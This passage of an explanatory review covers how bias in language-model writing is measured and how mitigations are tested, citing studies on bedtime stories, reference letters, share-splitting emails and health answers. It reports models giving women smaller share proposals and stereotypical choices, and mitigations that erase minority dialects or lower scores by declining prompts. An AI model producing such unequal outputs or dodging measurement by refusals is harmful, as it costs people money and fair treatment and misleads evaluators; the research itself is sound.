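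bias = (share of stories that fit the stereotype) − (share that reverse it)

All ten models scored above zero, from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean. In English, these scores had no detectable relation to the models' scores on the original multiple-choice questions. In Korean, the relation was slightly negative and barely significant: models that looked less biased on the questions tended to write more biased stories.

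Jin and colleagues also report that, within a model family, stronger models did better on the questions but worse in the stories. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with Korean story scores worsening from 0.13 for GPT-3.5 to 0.25 for GPT-4o. Anthropic's models do not fit it in English, where the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.10, better than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.16.

More recent models also score very differently from one format to another. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, ran seven tasks on seven models and calculated

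stereotype score = stereotypical choices ÷ prompts the model answered

When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between two people for a role or resource, it declined 23 percent of the prompts and made the stereotypical choice every time it answered, for a score of 1.00. On sentence completion, it declined under 2 percent and scored 0.57. These figures suggest that the format of the test matters a great deal. They do not support the broader conclusion Kumar and colleagues draw, that safety training makes models counter stereotypes on obvious tests of bias while leaving the stereotypes in place on subtler ones, because here the higher score came from the obvious test.

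The formula also leaves out prompts the model declines. A mitigation could therefore lower the score just by making the model decline questions it would have answered with a stereotype, even if the model's letters did not change.

### Do the scores match what readers see?

Free text avoids the problem of format, but someone still has to score it. For the bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 matched pairs and judge, on a scale from −2 to 2, which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. The readers agreed well on the four qualities that appeared often enough to judge, with reliability between 0.76 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

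The word counts matched these judgments only for communion, or warmth, where the correlation was 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) could all be due to chance. A likely reason is that stories often show agency through events. A girl who builds a raft and gets her friends across a flooded river is clearly in charge, even if the story never calls her "bold" or "determined". Warmth may depend more on words such as "kind" and "gentle", which a word list can catch.

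The finding that the models choose different words for daughters and sons still holds, but the readers' judgments affect what one can conclude about a mitigation. If software replaces "gentle" with "bold" wherever it can, the gap in agency words will close while the plot stays the same, and those judgments suggest that many people would notice little difference in who takes charge.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, with the same criteria. They measured its agreement with the readers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

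κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree 70 percent of the time and chance alone would give 50 percent, κ is 0.4. The study used a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. On the four qualities, the judge model's agreement with the human readers was between 0.18 and 0.36, which is modest for a recent and very capable model. The human ratings are also a limited standard, because all three readers were aged 18 to 25 and had engineering backgrounds, and parents might read the stories differently.

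In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) got a much better result from an older judge, GPT-4o. They asked models for essays on questions such as why women are better leaders than men, and then reversed the groups. In 93.3 percent of cases, GPT-4o matched the human label for how far an essay favored one group, while the human raters agreed with each other in 91.7 percent. These percentages are not corrected for chance, but even if chance alone would produce 75 percent agreement, κ for the judge would be about 0.73, twice the best figure for the stories.

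The difference probably comes mainly from the tasks. An essay that argues for one group states its bias openly, while a bedtime story only gives slightly more emphasis to adventure or kindness. A judge that reliably detects favoritism in an argument may therefore be poor at judging emphasis in a story or letter, so a developer has to compare its judgments with those of readers on the same kind of text.

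### When should texts about different groups differ?

So far, a smaller gap has counted as an improvement. The argument for making the gap as small as possible is strongest when the group has no bearing on the task. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. The model Grok 4 proposed 40 percent for the writer when the prompt identified him as male, but an equal split of 33 percent each when it identified the writer as female. The founder's gender is not evidence of what anyone contributed, so if this difference persists over many drafts, it costs women money without justification.

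Equal treatment is also easy to check by swapping the group and comparing the texts, and it avoids guesswork. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) examines what people expect from automatic text suggestions. Some respondents worried that adapting to a person's identity would lead to false assumptions and stereotypes. In one case, 39 percent thought software should never infer gender from a name.

Answers can be worded differently and still treat people equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* proposes checking whether the answers stay equivalent in the ways that matter to an expert in the field.

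But penalizing every change makes sense only if the right answer never depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups alike. They point to cases where this is a mistake. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

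Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half of the questions in each set call for a difference between two groups, and half call for none. They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct differences ÷ all questions that call for a difference

contextual awareness = correct differences ÷ (correct differences + differences drawn where none is due)

A model that treats everyone alike scores 0 on the first measure. A model that makes every correct distinction between people, but also makes distinctions wherever it shouldn't, scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

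Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. The researchers tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For instance, when asked to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were. But prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them draw more unwarranted distinctions.

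*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can recognize relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. The proposed method first asks the model whether the group should matter in this case, and only then asks for an answer. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, it gave higher difference awareness than the four alternatives tested. The ten models included the recent GPT-5.6-Luna. However, the difference awareness score would also rise if a model drew more distinctions between groups everywhere, and correctly telling the model whether the group should matter did not always improve its answer.

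All the questions in that experiment concern values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black Americans into a particular job. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the questions, accept that people may dispute the answers and may choose only the sets of questions that fit their purpose.

Even when groups really do differ, the difference can be misleading about an individual. If half of a group wants blunt advice and half wants gentle advice, a model that writes for the group's average will suit nobody. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes this problem in models that adapt to a user's culture, and reports that these models stereotyped less when given the user's earlier conversations instead of a list of demographic details.

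The user's own request is a safer basis for a difference between responses. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, counted adaptation to gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly asked for it. It accepted simpler explanations for children but set no separate standard for older people, because that would have required assumptions about their abilities.

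### A story, a letter and a question about health

Strict equality is too demanding a test for bedtime stories, because two stories will differ by chance even if the model is perfectly fair. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a better rule: when a child's interests are unknown, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. Under this rule, stories can still vary widely, and a parent can still ask for one about a girl who wants to join an all-boys football team, where gender should affect the plot.

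The case for equality is much stronger for a reference letter. If two applicants have the same record, their letters should differ only in names and pronouns, apart from chance. A letter is evidence about one person, so making it more forceful than the record supports would mislead the reader, even if the aim were to compensate for employers who may undervalue women. Wang and colleagues cite a related idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The argument for compensating works better for decisions about whom to encourage to apply.

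Health advice needs both principles. Suppose a woman and a man each ask a model about stomach pain. Its answer to her should probably mention pregnancy and its answer to him usually should not, so identical answers would serve one of them badly. Pregnancy is relevant to anyone who could be pregnant, including some trans men, so the model should ask rather than guess. But if the symptoms are otherwise the same, nothing justifies suggesting stress to the woman and a scan to the man. A single score for how much the two answers differ would combine the useful difference with the harmful one.

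Staab and colleagues try to separate them. Their judge model reads three answers for each group and rates the bias from 1 to 5. It also rates how relevant the difference is to the question and how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, both from 1 to 5, and gives refusals a score from 0 to 1. The combined score is

score = bias × (6 − relevance) ÷ 5 × (6 − acknowledgment) ÷ 5 × (1 − refusal ÷ 2)

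The score is 4 when the bias rating is 4, the model does not refuse, and relevance and acknowledgment get the lowest ratings. If the difference is highly relevant, as with pregnancy, the score drops to 0.8. The ratings correlated well with those of 47 people. One weakness is that acknowledging bias lowers the score just as much, so an answer that discusses bias and then offers the woman fewer shares might still get an acceptable score.

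### What a correction can remove

A mitigation can also make a text less biased by including less about a group. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative text. Showing erasure requires specifying what is missing and from which text, what information the text should reflect, what the alternative would be, how the emphasis differs, and which undesirable social pattern the omission repeats.

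For example, a user's notes might say that an applicant founded a support group for deaf students. If the corrected letter says only that she "was active in student life", it erases an achievement and repeats a pattern of leaving deaf people's work unmentioned. The same sentence would not be erasure if the notes never mentioned the group. A bias score could improve in either case, because the letter no longer contains anything specific to deaf people.

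Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods for reducing toxic language to GPT-2, and all four reduced toxicity. One method retrained the model. The others worked during generation, by changing the model's activations, combining its word probabilities with those of a smaller model, or choosing the least toxic of ten texts.

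The researchers then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on harmless tweets. The method that changes activations raised it by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English, the variety typical of white Americans, and 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English before any treatment, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of the method with the smaller model.

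Readers also noticed the damage when they compared the treated models' continuations of 100 unfinished tweets, half in each dialect, with the untreated model's. The quality of the text fell more in African American English than in the other dialect, and all the treated models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the examples used to teach the software what toxic language is. People had too often labelled harmless African American English as toxic, and many of the truly toxic comments were attacks on minorities. The software therefore learned to avoid the dialect and the names of minority groups along with the insults. A modern judge model with similar biases could have the same effect, and an average over all users might still show an improvement.

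### Testing a mitigation

A sound test starts with matched prompts for the kind of text that people will actually request, and runs them with and without the mitigation. It needs many texts, because it compares two gaps and each has its own margin of error:

improvement = (gap before) − (gap after)

Suppose a method halves the gap in the invented office's letters, so that "leader" appears in 27 percent of those about men and 21 percent of those about women, instead of 30 and 18. With 500 letters per gender before and after, the 6-point improvement has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the office would need about 1,600 letters in each of the four sets. The letters should come from many different prompts and names, because results from letters about Kelly alone may not hold for other names.

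The results should include each group's figure as well as the gap. If "leader" is used for 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the gap disappears whether the women's figure rises to 30 percent or the men's falls to 18, and an applicant would care which happened.

People should then read a sample of matched texts. It helps to hide which texts the mitigation has changed, and to hide names and pronouns so that the readers' own stereotypes don't affect their ratings. If a judge model's ratings match the readers' for every group, it can rate the rest. Each group has to be checked separately because a judge can be less reliable for some groups than for others. In OpenAI's study of users' names, the judge matched human ratings far better for Asian names than for Hispanic ones.

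The test also has to cover attributes that the method does not target. When Wan and Chang told GPT-3.5 to avoid bias in reference letters, the gender gap shrank but the differences by race grew. The test also needs several cues for each attribute, such as a name, a stated identity and a dialect, because *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change the conclusion.

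Quality should also be checked separately for each group. For letters, this includes counting invented claims, omitted facts from the user's notes, and refusals, and asking readers whether the text is fluent and specific. The test should also include prompts that call for a difference, such as the question about stomach pain or the story about the girl and the football team. A mitigation that removes that difference has failed on those prompts, even if the gap in the letters is small.
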